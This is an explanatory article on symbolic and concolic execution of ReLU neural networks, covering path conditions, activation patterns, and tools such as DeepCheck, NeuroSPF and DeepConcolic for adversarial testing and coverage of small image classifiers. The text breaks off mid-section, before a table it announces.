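# ReLU activation patterns as program paths: symbolic execution applied to neural networks

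## How a ReLU network becomes a program with branches

Symbolic execution analyses a computer program by running it on algebraic symbols instead of numbers. At each if-statement, the analysis records which inputs lead to each branch. The result is a list of paths through the program, with a description of exactly the inputs that follow each one. Software engineers have used the technique since the 1970s to find bugs and security holes. According to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018), symbolic execution tools accounted for nearly 30% of the bugs that Microsoft found by file fuzzing (feeding a program malformed files) while developing Windows 7.

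A neural network is a chain of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple fixed function. The most common choice of function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns a positive number unchanged and replaces anything else with zero, so it acts as an if-statement even when the network's code contains none. Researchers have therefore translated ReLU networks into branching programs and applied symbolic execution to them. This shows exactly what a network computes on whole sets of inputs, but the number of paths can double with every ReLU. Program analysts call this growth path explosion and have dealt with it for decades, so it matters whether the problem is really the same in networks and which of the existing remedies still work.

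### Symbolic execution on a small program

Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen (2005), in *DART*, explain the idea with a C function that amounts to this:

```
h(x, y):
    if x != y:
        if 2*x == x + 10:
            abort()
    return 0
```

Here abort() stands for a crash. Only x = 10 leads to it, so a tester who draws 32-bit integers at random has about one chance in four billion per attempt. Symbolic execution begins by setting x to a symbol a and y to a symbol b, each standing for any integer whatever. At the first test both outcomes are possible, so the analysis splits in two. One copy continues under the assumption a ≠ b and the other under a = b. The copy with a ≠ b soon meets the inner test, which reads 2a = a + 10 once the symbols are in place, and splits again. That makes three paths:

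- a = b, and the function returns 0
- a ≠ b and 2a ≠ a + 10, and the function returns 0
- a ≠ b and 2a = a + 10, and the function crashes

The conditions along a path, joined by "and", form its path condition. An input follows the path if and only if it satisfies the path condition. A constraint solver is a program that takes this condition and either finds an input that satisfies it or reports that none exists. Given the path condition of the crash, a solver might return a = 10, b = 0, an input that causes the crash.

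Some paths in a program's text are infeasible, meaning that no input follows them. In another example, Godefroid and colleagues replace the two tests with x == y and y == x + 10, and the crash requires both to hold. The solver finds that no integers satisfy both. Since this was the only path to the crash, this proves that the crash cannot happen.

The classic account of symbolic execution is King (1976), *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*. King and his colleagues at IBM had been building a symbolic executor called EFFIGY since 1973. King (1975) had already presented it in a conference paper, and at about the same time Boyer, Elspas and Levitt built a similar debugging system, *SELECT*. King defined symbolic execution on a toy language with integer variables, addition, subtraction, multiplication, and an IF that could test only whether an arithmetic expression is at least zero, which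 is almost exactly the test inside a ReLU.

He also pointed out that an IF does not fork the execution if the path condition already implies the test or its negation, because only one branch is then possible. The same IF can therefore fork on one path and not on another. King's example is a procedure with two loops that both count from 1 to N. The first loop can fork at every pass, but by the time it ends the path condition has fixed N, so the second loop never forks.

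A program with k independent if-statements in a row can have 2^k paths, and a loop whose length depends on the input can make the number of paths unlimited. King's binary search procedure has eleven paths on an array of five elements and infinitely many if the length of the array stays symbolic. Godefroid and colleagues measured how the number of paths grows in about 400 lines of C that implement an authentication protocol. Their tool needed 5 runs to search the program when its main function ran once, 85 when it ran twice and 6,260 when it ran three times. Godefroid later wrote in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that executing all feasible paths does not scale to large, realistic programs.

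That tool, DART, uses a variant of the method, now called concolic testing. Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005) coined the word from "concrete" and "symbolic" in *CUTE*, which extended the approach to inputs containing pointers. A concolic tool runs the program on an ordinary input and records the path condition. It then negates one of the recorded conditions, uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the altered list, and runs the program again on that input. On the function h above, DART's random first input was x = 269167349 and y = 889801541, which gave the path condition a ≠ b and 2a ≠ a + 10. Negating the last condition gave x = 10, and the second run crashed. The solver has less to do than in King's scheme because each run proves that its path is feasible.

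DART and CUTE handle only linear arithmetic constraints, a restriction that suits neural networks very well. In a linear constraint, the program multiplies inputs only by constants, adds the results and compares the sum with zero. DART's default solver was lp_solve, a linear-programming package. When DART meets a product of two input-dependent values, it uses the concrete values from the current run instead, and from then on it can no longer guarantee that it has covered every path. If the search never needs this fallback, or a similar one for pointers, and runs out of conditions to negate, then DART has exercised every path and no input crashes the program.

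### A neuron as an if-statement

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is its pre-activation, usually written z. The neuron then applies an activation function to z and outputs the result. Neurons come in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer often applies no activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Afterward, they are constants, and only the inputs vary.

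With ReLU as the activation function, the neuron computes max(0, z). Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as program code along these lines:

```
z = w1*v1 + w2*v2 + ... + wk*vk + b
if z > 0: return z
else:     return 0
```

King's test was "at least zero" and this one is "greater than zero", but the difference doesn't affect the output because both branches return 0 at z = 0. A program that runs this code for every neuron, layer by layer, computes the same function as the network.

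A neuron's phase is the branch it takes on a given input, which is on if z is positive and off otherwise. The list of all phases in the network is the activation pattern, which corresponds to a path through the program. A network with n ReLUs has 2^n conceivable patterns. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, note that a layer of n ReLUs can be written as a single case distinction with 2^n mutually exclusive cases, or as n two-way if-statements in a row. The second version has exponentially fewer branches in its text but the same number of paths.

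Schlüter and Nolte call ReLU networks an extremely benign use case for symbolic execution. One reason is that the program has no loops whose length depends on the input, since the sum over the weights always has the same number of terms. King conceded that the tree of paths is infinite for most programs, but for a ReLU network it is finite, though possibly enormous.

### Three neurons worked in full

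Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the following network:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h3 = ReLU(h1 - h2)
y  = h2 + h3
```

The value h2 goes both to h3 and directly to the output, a shortcut that keeps the example to three neurons. If we write the states of h1, h2 and h3 in order, with 1 for on and 0 for off, there are eight conceivable patterns, from 000 to 111.

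Symbolic execution starts with an empty path condition and the whole unit square. The test in h1 forks, because x1 + x2 is greater than 1 in one half of the square and not in the other. The test in h2 forks again on both sides. The two diagonals have now cut the square into four triangles. What happens at h3 differs from triangle to triangle:

- With h1 and h2 both on, the pre-activation of h3 is (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − 1. This can have either sign, so the test forks, at x2 = 1/2.
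- With h1 on and h2 off, it is x1 + x2 − 1, which the path condition already requires to be positive. There is no fork and h3 is on.
- With h1 off and h2 on, it is −(x1 − x2), which the path condition already requires to be negative. There is no fork and h3 is off.
- With both off, it is 0, and h3 is off.

So the third if-statement forks on one path out of four, and five patterns are feasible.

| Pattern (h1 h2 h3) | Path condition within the unit square | Area | Output y |
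|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2, x2 > 1/2 | 1/8 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| 110 | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2, x2 ≤ 1/2 | 1/8 | x1 − x2 |
| 101 | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 1/4 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| 010 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 > x2 | 1/4 | x1 − x2 |
| 000 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The area is the chance that a uniformly random input follows the path. The five areas add up to 1 because every input follows some path, and no input follows two, since any two paths take opposite branches at some test.

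The other three patterns, 100, 011 and 001, are infeasible. Infeasible patterns arise easily. *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (Böing, Howar and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest case, a network with one input and two ReLUs whose weights are w and −w. With no biases, the two neurons can never both be on.

An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that every activation region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. All five regions in the example are triangles. The network is affine on each of them, so its output there is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

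But the last column of the table contains only three different functions. The network computes x1 + x2 − 1 on the adjacent regions 111 and 101, and x1 − x2 on the adjacent regions 110 and 010. Someone who saw only the network's inputs and outputs would find three pieces, with areas 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. These are its linear regions, connected sets of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. Hanin and Rolnick complain that the literature often confuses linear regions with activation regions. A network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and they show that the two counts are very similar for typical weights.

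The two mergers in the example have different causes. Regions 110 and 010 differ only in the phase of h1, which reaches the output only through h3, and h3 is off in both, so this merger would survive small changes to the weights. Regions 111 and 101 merge only because of the exact values of the weights. If the output were h2 + 1.1·h3, they would compute different functions, and there would be four linear regions instead of three. An ordinary program can also have two paths that return the same expression, and an analysis that lists paths will list both.

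### Why one path is a linear program

The example worked out neatly because every condition in the table is linear in x1 and x2, even the one that came from h3, which sits behind two other ReLUs. This holds at any depth. Suppose that someone fixes the activation pattern in advance. A neuron that is on returns its pre-activation, and a neuron that is off returns zero, so each ReLU now just multiplies by a known constant, 1 or 0. Put these constants for the first layer on the diagonal of a matrix D1, and let W1, W2 and b1, b2 be the weights and biases of the first two layers. The pre-activations are then

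```
z1 = W1 x + b1
z2 = W2 D1 z1 + b2
   = (W2 D1 W1) x + (W2 D1 b1 + b2)
```

Everything in brackets is constant, so the second layer's pre-activations are affine in the original input x. Repeating the step gives the same result for every later layer. As Schlüter and Nolte observe, symbolic execution therefore never has to store a growing formula. One matrix and one vector are enough to represent the state at any point on the path.

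The path condition then consists of one linear inequality per ReLU, which requires an affine expression in the input to be either positive or at most zero. Finding the largest output on that path means maximising an affine function subject to these inequalities, which is a linear program. To check whether y can exceed 0.8 under pattern 110 in the example, the solver maximises x1 − x2 subject to the conditions in the table. The maximum is 1, at the corner (1, 0), so y can exceed 0.8. Adding the requirement x2 ≥ 0.3 lowers the maximum to 0.7, so a single call to the solver rules out y > 0.8 for all of the infinitely many inputs on that path that meet the requirement. Five such calls, one per path, answer a question of this kind for the whole square.

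Linear-programming solvers work with "at least" and "at most", not with strict inequalities. If all the strict conditions are relaxed to fit, the infeasible pattern 100 gains solutions, which are the points on the zero-area line segment where x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 ≤ x2. This does not affect bounds on the output, since the two branches of a ReLU agree at zero, but it can make the count of feasible patterns too high. The usual remedy is to add a variable t, require the pre-activation of every neuron that is on to be at least t, and maximise t. The pattern is feasible exactly when the maximum is positive.

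King's language allowed multiplication of variables, so his path conditions were polynomial inequalities over the integers, and he noted that no theorem prover can decide all of those. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2020) report in *Constraint Solving with Deep Learning for Symbolic Execution* that constraint solving is still the most time-consuming part of symbolic execution for ordinary software. The condition for a single path through a ReLU network is far easier to solve because it is a linear program over real numbers, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. This is about as easy as a path condition can be, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of paths.

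The concolic loop works unchanged on a ReLU network. On the input (0.9, 0.2), the example network has activation pattern 110 and y is 0.7. A depth-first search like DART's then runs as follows.

1. Negate the condition from h3. The solver returns, say, (0.9, 0.6), and the run takes path 111.
2. Both branches of h3 now have a run, so go back and negate the condition from h2. The solver returns (0.5, 0.9), with path 101. Negating h3 here would give 100, and the solver reports no solution.
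3. Go back to h1. The solver returns (0.5, 0.2), with path 010. Negating h3 gives 011, again without solution.
4. Negate h2. The solver returns (0.2, 0.5), with path 000. Negating h3 gives 001, and there is no solution here either.

No branch condition is left to negate, so the search stops after five runs and seven solver calls. It never has to fall back on concrete numbers, because a ReLU network never multiplies two input-dependent values. DART's guarantee of complete coverage therefore applies, in principle, to every ReLU network.

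In practice, running time depends a lot on when the solver checks for infeasible paths. If the first few conditions on a path contradict each other, every path that begins with them is infeasible, and one solver call rules them all out. Böing and colleagues tested this on a network with 19 ReLUs, which has 524,288 conceivable patterns. Listing every pattern and then checking its conditions had not finished after five days. Checking after each layer and dropping the contradictory beginnings took five hours, or 50 minutes on parallel processors. Only about 1% of the conceivable patterns in their tests were feasible.

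Enumerating the feasible paths of a second network, with 38 ReLUs, took 15 hours, even in parallel. Checking one property against the resulting list then took under six minutes. MathSAT, a general solver that handles logic and linear arithmetic together, proved the same property in 43 minutes without enumerating the paths. Enumeration therefore saves time only when there are many properties to check on the same network. These are preliminary experiments on tiny networks, and the authors describe their implementation as very unoptimised, so the relative times matter more than the absolute ones.

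### Which networks the translation covers

The argument requires an activation function with finitely many affine pieces and linear conditions for choosing between them. ReLU meets these requirements, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Leaky ReLU changes only the last line of the code above, to `return 0.01*z`. The hard hyperbolic tangent, which cuts values off at −1 and 1, has three pieces, so it needs two tests. Hanin and Rolnick's proof that activation regions are convex holds for all three functions. Convolutions and average pooling are affine, so they add no branches.

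Max-pooling, common in image classifiers, passes on the largest of a small group of values. It also translates exactly into branches, since u > v is a linear test whenever u and v are affine in the input. The three-neuron network is an example. Its output y = h2 + ReLU(h1 − h2) is the maximum of h1 and h2, because it equals h1 when h1 is larger and h2 otherwise. For larger pools, the number of paths depends on how one writes the program. Finding the largest of four values by keeping a running maximum takes three tests and can follow eight paths, while a program that branches directly on which value is largest has four paths.

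Many classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the final scores into probabilities. Softmax is not piecewise affine, but it preserves the order of the scores, so Gopinath and colleagues remove it and choose the class with the largest score. The condition that class A scores higher than class B then becomes one more linear inequality.

All of this is exact for real numbers, but computers round. King warned that many algebraic simplifications cannot be used if the simplified formula must reproduce the machine's results to the last digit, and multiplying a network's matrices together in advance is one of these simplifications. An input very close to the border between two activation regions may take one branch in exact arithmetic and the other on the hardware.

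The translation does not work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or for the attention mechanism of transformers, which multiplies input-dependent quantities together. No finite list of if-statements with affine branches reproduces either exactly.

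## DeepCheck: the path condition of a single image

To study image classifiers, Gopinath and colleagues translated ReLU networks into if-statements, and they avoided path explosion by following a single path. Their tool, DeepCheck, runs the translated program on one image and records the path condition. It then ranks the pixels by their influence on the result and searches for one or two that can change the label without changing the activation pattern. DeepCheck dates from 2018 and is now mostly of historical interest, but no later tool applies symbolic execution to neural networks so directly.

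The test network classifies MNIST images, handwritten digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels, with 92% accuracy. It has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of ten ReLUs each, and ten outputs, one score per digit. Thirty ReLUs allow about a billion conceivable activation patterns, and each DeepCheck search covers one of them.

### Coefficients and importance scores

DeepCheck builds each neuron's affine expression while the program runs, by giving each value an array with one coefficient per pixel. The array of pixel j starts with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The code for a neuron then does its arithmetic twice, once on the numbers and once on the arrays:

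```
z = b
c = [0, ..., 0]
for each incoming value v with array a and weight w:
    z = z + w*v
    c = c + w*a
if z > 0: return z, c
else:     return 0, [0, ..., 0]
```

When the earlier three-neuron network receives the input (0.9, 0.2), neuron h1 is on with the array (1, 1), and h2 is on with (1, −1). Subtracting h2's array from h1's gives (0, 2) for h3, but h3's pre-activation is −0.6, so it is off and its array becomes (0, 0). The output y = h2 + h3 therefore has the array (1, −1), which represents x1 − x2, the expression in the table for pattern 110. The constant terms must be tracked in the same way.

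These coefficients are also the network's gradient at that image, the rates at which the output changes with each input. The network equals the affine expression throughout the activation region, and the derivative of an affine expression with respect to a pixel is that pixel's coefficient. Machine-learning software gets the same numbers from a single backward pass. In *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, a longer conference version from 2019, Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues accept that any gradient-based method could compute these coefficients. Symbolic execution adds the path condition, which shows exactly how far from the image the gradient stays the same.

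DeepCheck takes the expression for the label that the network chose and scores each pixel in three ways:

- *co* is the coefficient itself
- *abs* is the absolute value of the coefficient
- *coi* is the coefficient multiplied by the pixel's value

For the input (0.9, 0.2), x1 and x2 have co scores of 1 and −1, abs scores of 1 and 1, and coi scores of 0.9 and −0.2. Co and abs measure how sensitive the label's score is to a change in a pixel, and coi measures how much the pixel's current value contributes to that score.

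On the MNIST images, the pixels with the highest coi scores traced the digits most closely. Gopinath and colleagues concede that this result is "a little obvious", because the background pixels are black and have the value zero, so their coi scores are zero whatever their coefficients. On one image of a 3, the pixel with the highest co score was in the second row from the bottom, and it was not among the top ten for coi.

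All three scores also leave out the competing labels. A pixel that raises the outputs for 3 and 8 equally can therefore rank high even though changing it cannot turn a 3 into an 8.

### The one-pixel search

To test whether a single pixel can change the label, DeepCheck proceeds as follows.

1. It makes the pixel symbolic and fixes the other 783 at their values in the image.
2. It writes down the path condition. Each ReLU contributes an inequality of the form B + C·p > 0 or B + C·p ≤ 0, where p is the symbolic pixel and B absorbs everything fixed. If C is zero, the inequality drops out.
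3. It requires some other label to have the highest score, and p to stay within the range of legal pixel values.
4. It passes all this to Z3, a general constraint solver. Any solution is a pixel value that changes the label and preserves the activation pattern.

Suppose the three-neuron network labels an input "high" if y is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. The input (0.9, 0.2) gives y = 0.7, so its label is high. If x2 is symbolic, the path condition for pattern 110 reduces to 0.1 < x2 ≤ 0.5. A low label requires 0.9 − x2 ≤ 0.5, so any x2 from 0.4 to 0.5 is an attack.

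With one symbolic pixel, every inequality is an upper or lower bound on one number. But Gopinath and colleagues found that a straightforward concolic run could take considerable time to build one path condition, and that the result could be hard for a modern solver to handle. The solver had to parse these simple bounds as long, unsimplified expressions. The coefficient arrays solve this problem by simplifying each expression before it goes to Z3.

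Gopinath and colleagues took ten images from the training data, one for each digit, and tried every pixel in each. For two-pixel attacks, they tried only the 741 pairs among the 39 pixels with the highest coi scores, because a full image has more than 300,000 pairs.

| Digit | Attackable pixels | Rank of the first attackable pixel by coi | Top coi pixels needed for a two-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
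| 0 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 36 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 47 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 19 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

Every image had at least one attackable pixel. A scan from the top left corner took between 71 and 516 attempts to find one, while the coi ranking took at most 21. Some of that difference must come from skipping the black background.

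For nine of the ten digits, the four highest-ranked pixels included a successful pair, so trying the six possible pairs was enough. Five of these successes were guaranteed, because one of the top two pixels for the digits 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7 was attackable by itself. Any pair that includes such a pixel succeeds, since the other pixel can keep its old value. The pairs achieved something new only for 1, 3, 8 and 9. For the 2, no pair worked until the list included the image's one attackable pixel, at rank 19.

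Results from ten training images and a network with 30 hidden neurons are weak evidence about classifiers in general. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simple networks, with accuracy below the state of the art, because their implementation could analyse them.

### The cost of staying on one path

The 2019 version wrongly treats an unsuccessful search as proof that the network is robust to changes in the chosen pixels, because the search covers only one activation region. In the three-neuron example, if x1 is symbolic instead and x2 is held at 0.2, the path condition requires x1 > 0.8, so y = x1 − 0.2 stays above 0.6 and the solver finds no attack. Yet x1 = 0.6 gives y = 0.4 and the label "low". DeepCheck would miss this attack because h1 switches off when x1 falls to 0.8, even though the output is x1 − x2 on both sides of that border.

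This is easy to fix when only one pixel is symbolic. Changing that pixel moves the image along a straight line, so a search could cross each border into the next region until the pixel reaches the end of its range. With many symbolic pixels, the search would have to visit far more regions, so path explosion would again be a problem.

Gopinath and colleagues argue for looking at the original path because other testing tools could overlook attacks that stay on it. Coverage-driven tools of the time, such as *DeepConcolic*, looked for inputs that switch on new neurons. For comparison, the researchers attacked the image of a 3 with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts many pixels at once in the direction the gradient indicates. It altered almost every pixel of the digit and produced a very different activation pattern, whereas DeepCheck had needed to change only one pixel and kept the pattern.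 They suggest retraining networks on pattern-preserving attacks, though a comparison on one image cannot show how common such attacks are.

DeepCheck was also applied to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 76% accuracy. The network represents each word by 30 numbers, and DeepCheck adds up their importance scores to find the most important words. It makes those words symbolic and solves for new values. The new values rarely match a real word, so the tool substitutes the nearest real word and runs the network again. In one negative review, replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" made the network classify it as positive.

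The substitution can change the activation pattern, so the solver's answer is unconfirmed until the network has run on the new sentence. For seven of the eleven reviews, choosing words by importance required fewer replacements than choosing them at random, and for the other four it required more.

### NeuroSPF: networks in a standard symbolic executor

*NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) reuses an existing tool, whereas DeepCheck needed its own tooling. It translates a network trained with the Keras library into Java and runs it in Symbolic PathFinder (SPF), a widely used symbolic executor for Java programs. NeuroSPF handles convolutional and pooling layers, and users can make either inputs or weights symbolic.

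Loading the weights was slow because SPF runs Java in its own virtual machine, which interprets the program one instruction at a time and is very slow at reading files. NeuroSPF therefore loads them through special "peer" classes, which run in the ordinary Java virtual machine. Usman and colleagues measured the effect by classifying 100 images with each of three networks. Two of the networks classify MNIST digits, and the third, which has 15 layers and about 890,000 parameters, classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

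| Network | Keras | Translated Java | SPF without peer classes | NeuroSPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, low quality | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | over 1 hour | 34.1 s |
| MNIST, high quality | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 2,424.3 s | 43.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 s | 4.2 s | over 1 hour | 1,908.1 s |

So the peer classes made the larger network usable, but NeuroSPF still ran it about 19,000 times slower than Keras. These times measure only the overhead of running a network inside SPF. Usman and colleagues warn that a symbolic analysis depends on how many variables are symbolic and how many paths result, and that making all inputs symbolic "will likely not scale". In their demonstration, they made one pixel symbolic near the centre of an image of an 8. After 54 seconds, NeuroSPF found that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 (out of 255) changed the label to 9.

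Symbolic weights make it possible to repair a network. In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) add an unknown correction δ to a few weights in one layer, then run the network on some images it classifies correctly and some it misclassifies. The values v entering that layer are known numbers, so a neuron's pre-activation is a sum of terms like (w + δ)·v, which is linear in the corrections. If two successive layers had symbolic weights, the corrections would multiply each other and the expression would no longer be linear.

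For an inner layer, the solver looks for corrections that give the neurons the phases typical of correctly classified images. For the last layer, the constraints directly require the correct label to have the highest score. Neither repair raised accuracy on ordinary test images by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The largest gain came on an MNIST network that had learned, from tampered training data, to classify any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. Last-layer repair, which does not use activation patterns, raised the network's accuracy on images with the square from 10.38% to 55.94% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 3.11 points. The repair based on activation patterns gained 1.81 points. SPF took 15 to 60 minutes to produce the constraints for each digit, and Z3 solved them within a minute.

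### What became of the approach

Three of the researchers have since moved from complete patterns to partial ones. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present a tool that learns rules from data, such as "if these neurons in this layer are on and those are off, the label is 2". A rule leaves the phases of most neurons unspecified, so it covers many activation regions. Instead of SPF, the tool uses Marabou, a neural network solver, to try to prove the rule for all inputs in a box around the training images that satisfy it.

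On an MNIST network, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that uses thresholds on neuron values instead of on/off phases. For an on/off rule for the digit 2, it could exclude only six of the nine wrong labels in 20 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues also learned rules for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Their rule for predicting CLIP's mistakes is statistical and has no proof. On test images, it was right in 36% of the cases where it applied.

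General program analysers still perform poorly on neural networks. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) contains 32 networks written in C, with 607 properties to check. Leading software verifiers struggled to give correct verdicts, partly because they do not fully support the C mathematics library and partly because the larger networks were too complex. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes software verifiers as significantly less scalable than dedicated network verifiers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because software verifiers reproduce the computer's rounding, while the dedicated tools assume exact arithmetic.

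*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) applies concolic testing to transformers. DeepCheck's question about single pixels, however, is now addressed by verifiers that are not tied to one activation pattern. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes how one of them, Calzone, proves that no attack on a few pixels exists. Calzone picks larger groups of pixels so that every possible small group lies inside at least one of them, then verifies the network for each larger group with all of its pixels free to vary.

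Such proofs are hard to get even for one pixel. An earlier method that computes bounds layer by layer often failed in the one-pixel experiments of *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025). *FocusBranch* (2026) continues this work with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose to settle it.

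## DeepConcolic: choosing which activation patterns to test

DeepCheck examined only the activation pattern of one image. A network of practical size has too many patterns to test them all, so a tester who wants to go beyond one has to choose which to test. Software testers choose using a coverage criterion, a list of requirements that the tests must meet between them, such as running each line of the program. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to networks. Its tool, DeepConcolic, takes a list of requirements about neurons and uses the concolic loop to look for an input that meets each one. Coverage is the percentage of requirements that the tests meet.

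### Coverage criteria for neurons

Neuron coverage requires every hidden neuron to be on for at least one test. Pei and colleagues introduced it with their testing tool *DeepXplore* (2017), arguing that ordinary code coverage is a poor measure for networks. Almost any image runs through the same lines of matrix arithmetic, so a few tests can execute all the code.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the network version of statement coverage, which requires the tests to execute every statement in a program. Neuron coverage is slightly weaker, because in the if-statement given earlier for a ReLU, it requires some test to reach `return z` but none to reach `return 0`. In the three-neuron network, the input (0.9, 0.6) turns on all three neurons, so one test gives 100% neuron coverage but visits only one of the five feasible patterns.

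Sign-sign coverage is stricter. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which avionics guidance uses for the most critical software. MC/DC applies to decisions that combine several conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", four tests are enough:

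| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and they have different outcomes. The same is true of tests 3 and 4 for b = 0, and of tests 1 and 4 for c ≠ 4.

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. To cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the tests must include two inputs for which both neurons have different phases but every other neuron in the earlier layer has the same phase. The three-neuron network has two such pairs, h1 with h3 and h2 with h3. Inputs with patterns 000 and 101 cover h1 and h3, and inputs with patterns 110 and 101 cover h2 and h3. Three tests therefore give full sign-sign coverage, although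 none of them has pattern 010 or 111.

The comparison with MC/DC is imperfect because the phases in one layer of a network do not determine the phases in the next, whereas the truth values of the conditions in the avionics example do determine the decision. Patterns 110 and 111, for example, have the same phases in h1 and h2 but different phases in h3. Sign-sign coverage never requires a pair of tests like that, so Sun and colleagues added criteria that also count a large change in a neuron's value.

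Neuron boundary coverage sets an upper and a lower bound for each neuron's pre-activation, such as the extremes it reached on the training data, and requires a test beyond each bound. The closest software equivalent is boundary-value testing, which tries values at and beyond the ends of a variable's expected range. Neuron boundary coverage has little to do with paths, because a pre-activation can cross a bound without any neuron changing phase.

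For a network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 ReLUs, the smallest that Sun and colleagues used for sign-sign coverage, the checklists have these lengths:

| Criterion | Software counterpart | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Statement coverage | 152 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Boundary-value testing | 304 |
| Sign-sign coverage between hidden layers | MC/DC | 2,860 |
| Every activation pattern | Path coverage | up to 2^152, about 6 × 10^45 |

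Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, since a neuron that changes phase between two tests must be on in one of them.

### The linear program for one flip

DeepConcolic starts with one or more ordinary images and repeats the following steps.

1. It picks an unmet item and the existing test that is closest to meeting it. For neuron coverage, this is the test with the highest pre-activation for a neuron that no test has turned on. Typical values differ between layers, so the tool rescales them before comparing neurons.
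2. It solves a linear program for a new input that meets the item and stays as close as possible to the chosen test.
3. It accepts the new input if this lies within a set distance of an image with a known label. Otherwise it tries again, and it gives up on the item when the computation becomes too expensive.

Afterwards, a separate check compares the network's label for each test with the known label of the nearest image. If the two labels differ, the test is an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently.

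The linear program keeps the phases of all neurons in earlier layers and flips the chosen one. Suppose that the three-neuron network has one test, (0.9, 0.2), with pattern 110, and that the unmet item is to turn on h3. If d is the largest change to either input, the program is

```
minimise d
subject to
  -d <= x1 - 0.9 <= d
  -d <= x2 - 0.2 <= d
  x1 + x2 - 1 >= 0      (h1 stays on)
  x1 - x2 >= 0          (h2 stays on)
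  2*x2 - 1 >= 0         (h3 turns on)
  0 <= x1 <= 1,  0 <= x2 <= 1
```

The minimum is d = 0.3, and one solution is (0.9, 0.5). The pre-activation of h3 is zero there, which Sun and colleagues count as on. In a larger network, the program has separate variables for each neuron's pre-activation and output. But it leaves out the later layers and the phases of the other neurons in the chosen neuron's layer, because they cannot affect the chosen neuron.

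If the network labels an input "high" when y is above 0.5, as in the DeepCheck example, the new test has a different label, since y has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. Flipping h3 led the search to this adversarial example but didn't cause the label change, which had already happened at x2 = 0.4, before h3 turned on.

For sign-sign coverage, the program flips the phase of one neuron in each of two adjacent layers. It keeps the other phases in the earlier layer and all phases in the layers before it. For neuron boundary coverage, it keeps the existing activation pattern and requires the pre-activation to pass the bound.

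Fixing the earlier phases makes the problem linear, but it can also exclude solutions. For example, a second test, (0.5, 0.2), has pattern 010. The pre-activation of h3 is −0.3 there and −0.6 at (0.9, 0.2), so DeepConcolic ranks the second test as closer to turning h3 on. But the linear program that starts from the second test has no solution, because it requires pattern 011, which is infeasible. Starting from (0.9, 0.2) would have succeeded. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* describes the linear-programming method as guaranteed to find a pair of inputs whenever one exists, but this can only be true of inputs that have the phases fixed in advance. A failed item in DeepConcolic's checklist therefore does not prove that the neuron can never be on.

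The method also needs a linear measure of distance, such as the largest change to any pixel. The number of changed pixels is not linear, so DeepConcolic handles it with a global optimisation method instead of the linear program. Sun and colleagues also call this optimisation symbolic analysis, though it does not solve a path condition.

### Coverage reached and adversarial examples found

Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 12 hours on a 24-core machine. They do not give the size of either network. They compared it with DeepXplore, which follows gradients to find inputs on which several networks disagree and also tries to turn on new neurons. DeepXplore has three modes, which restrict the input changes to lighting, occlusion or blackout. The table shows the neuron coverage.

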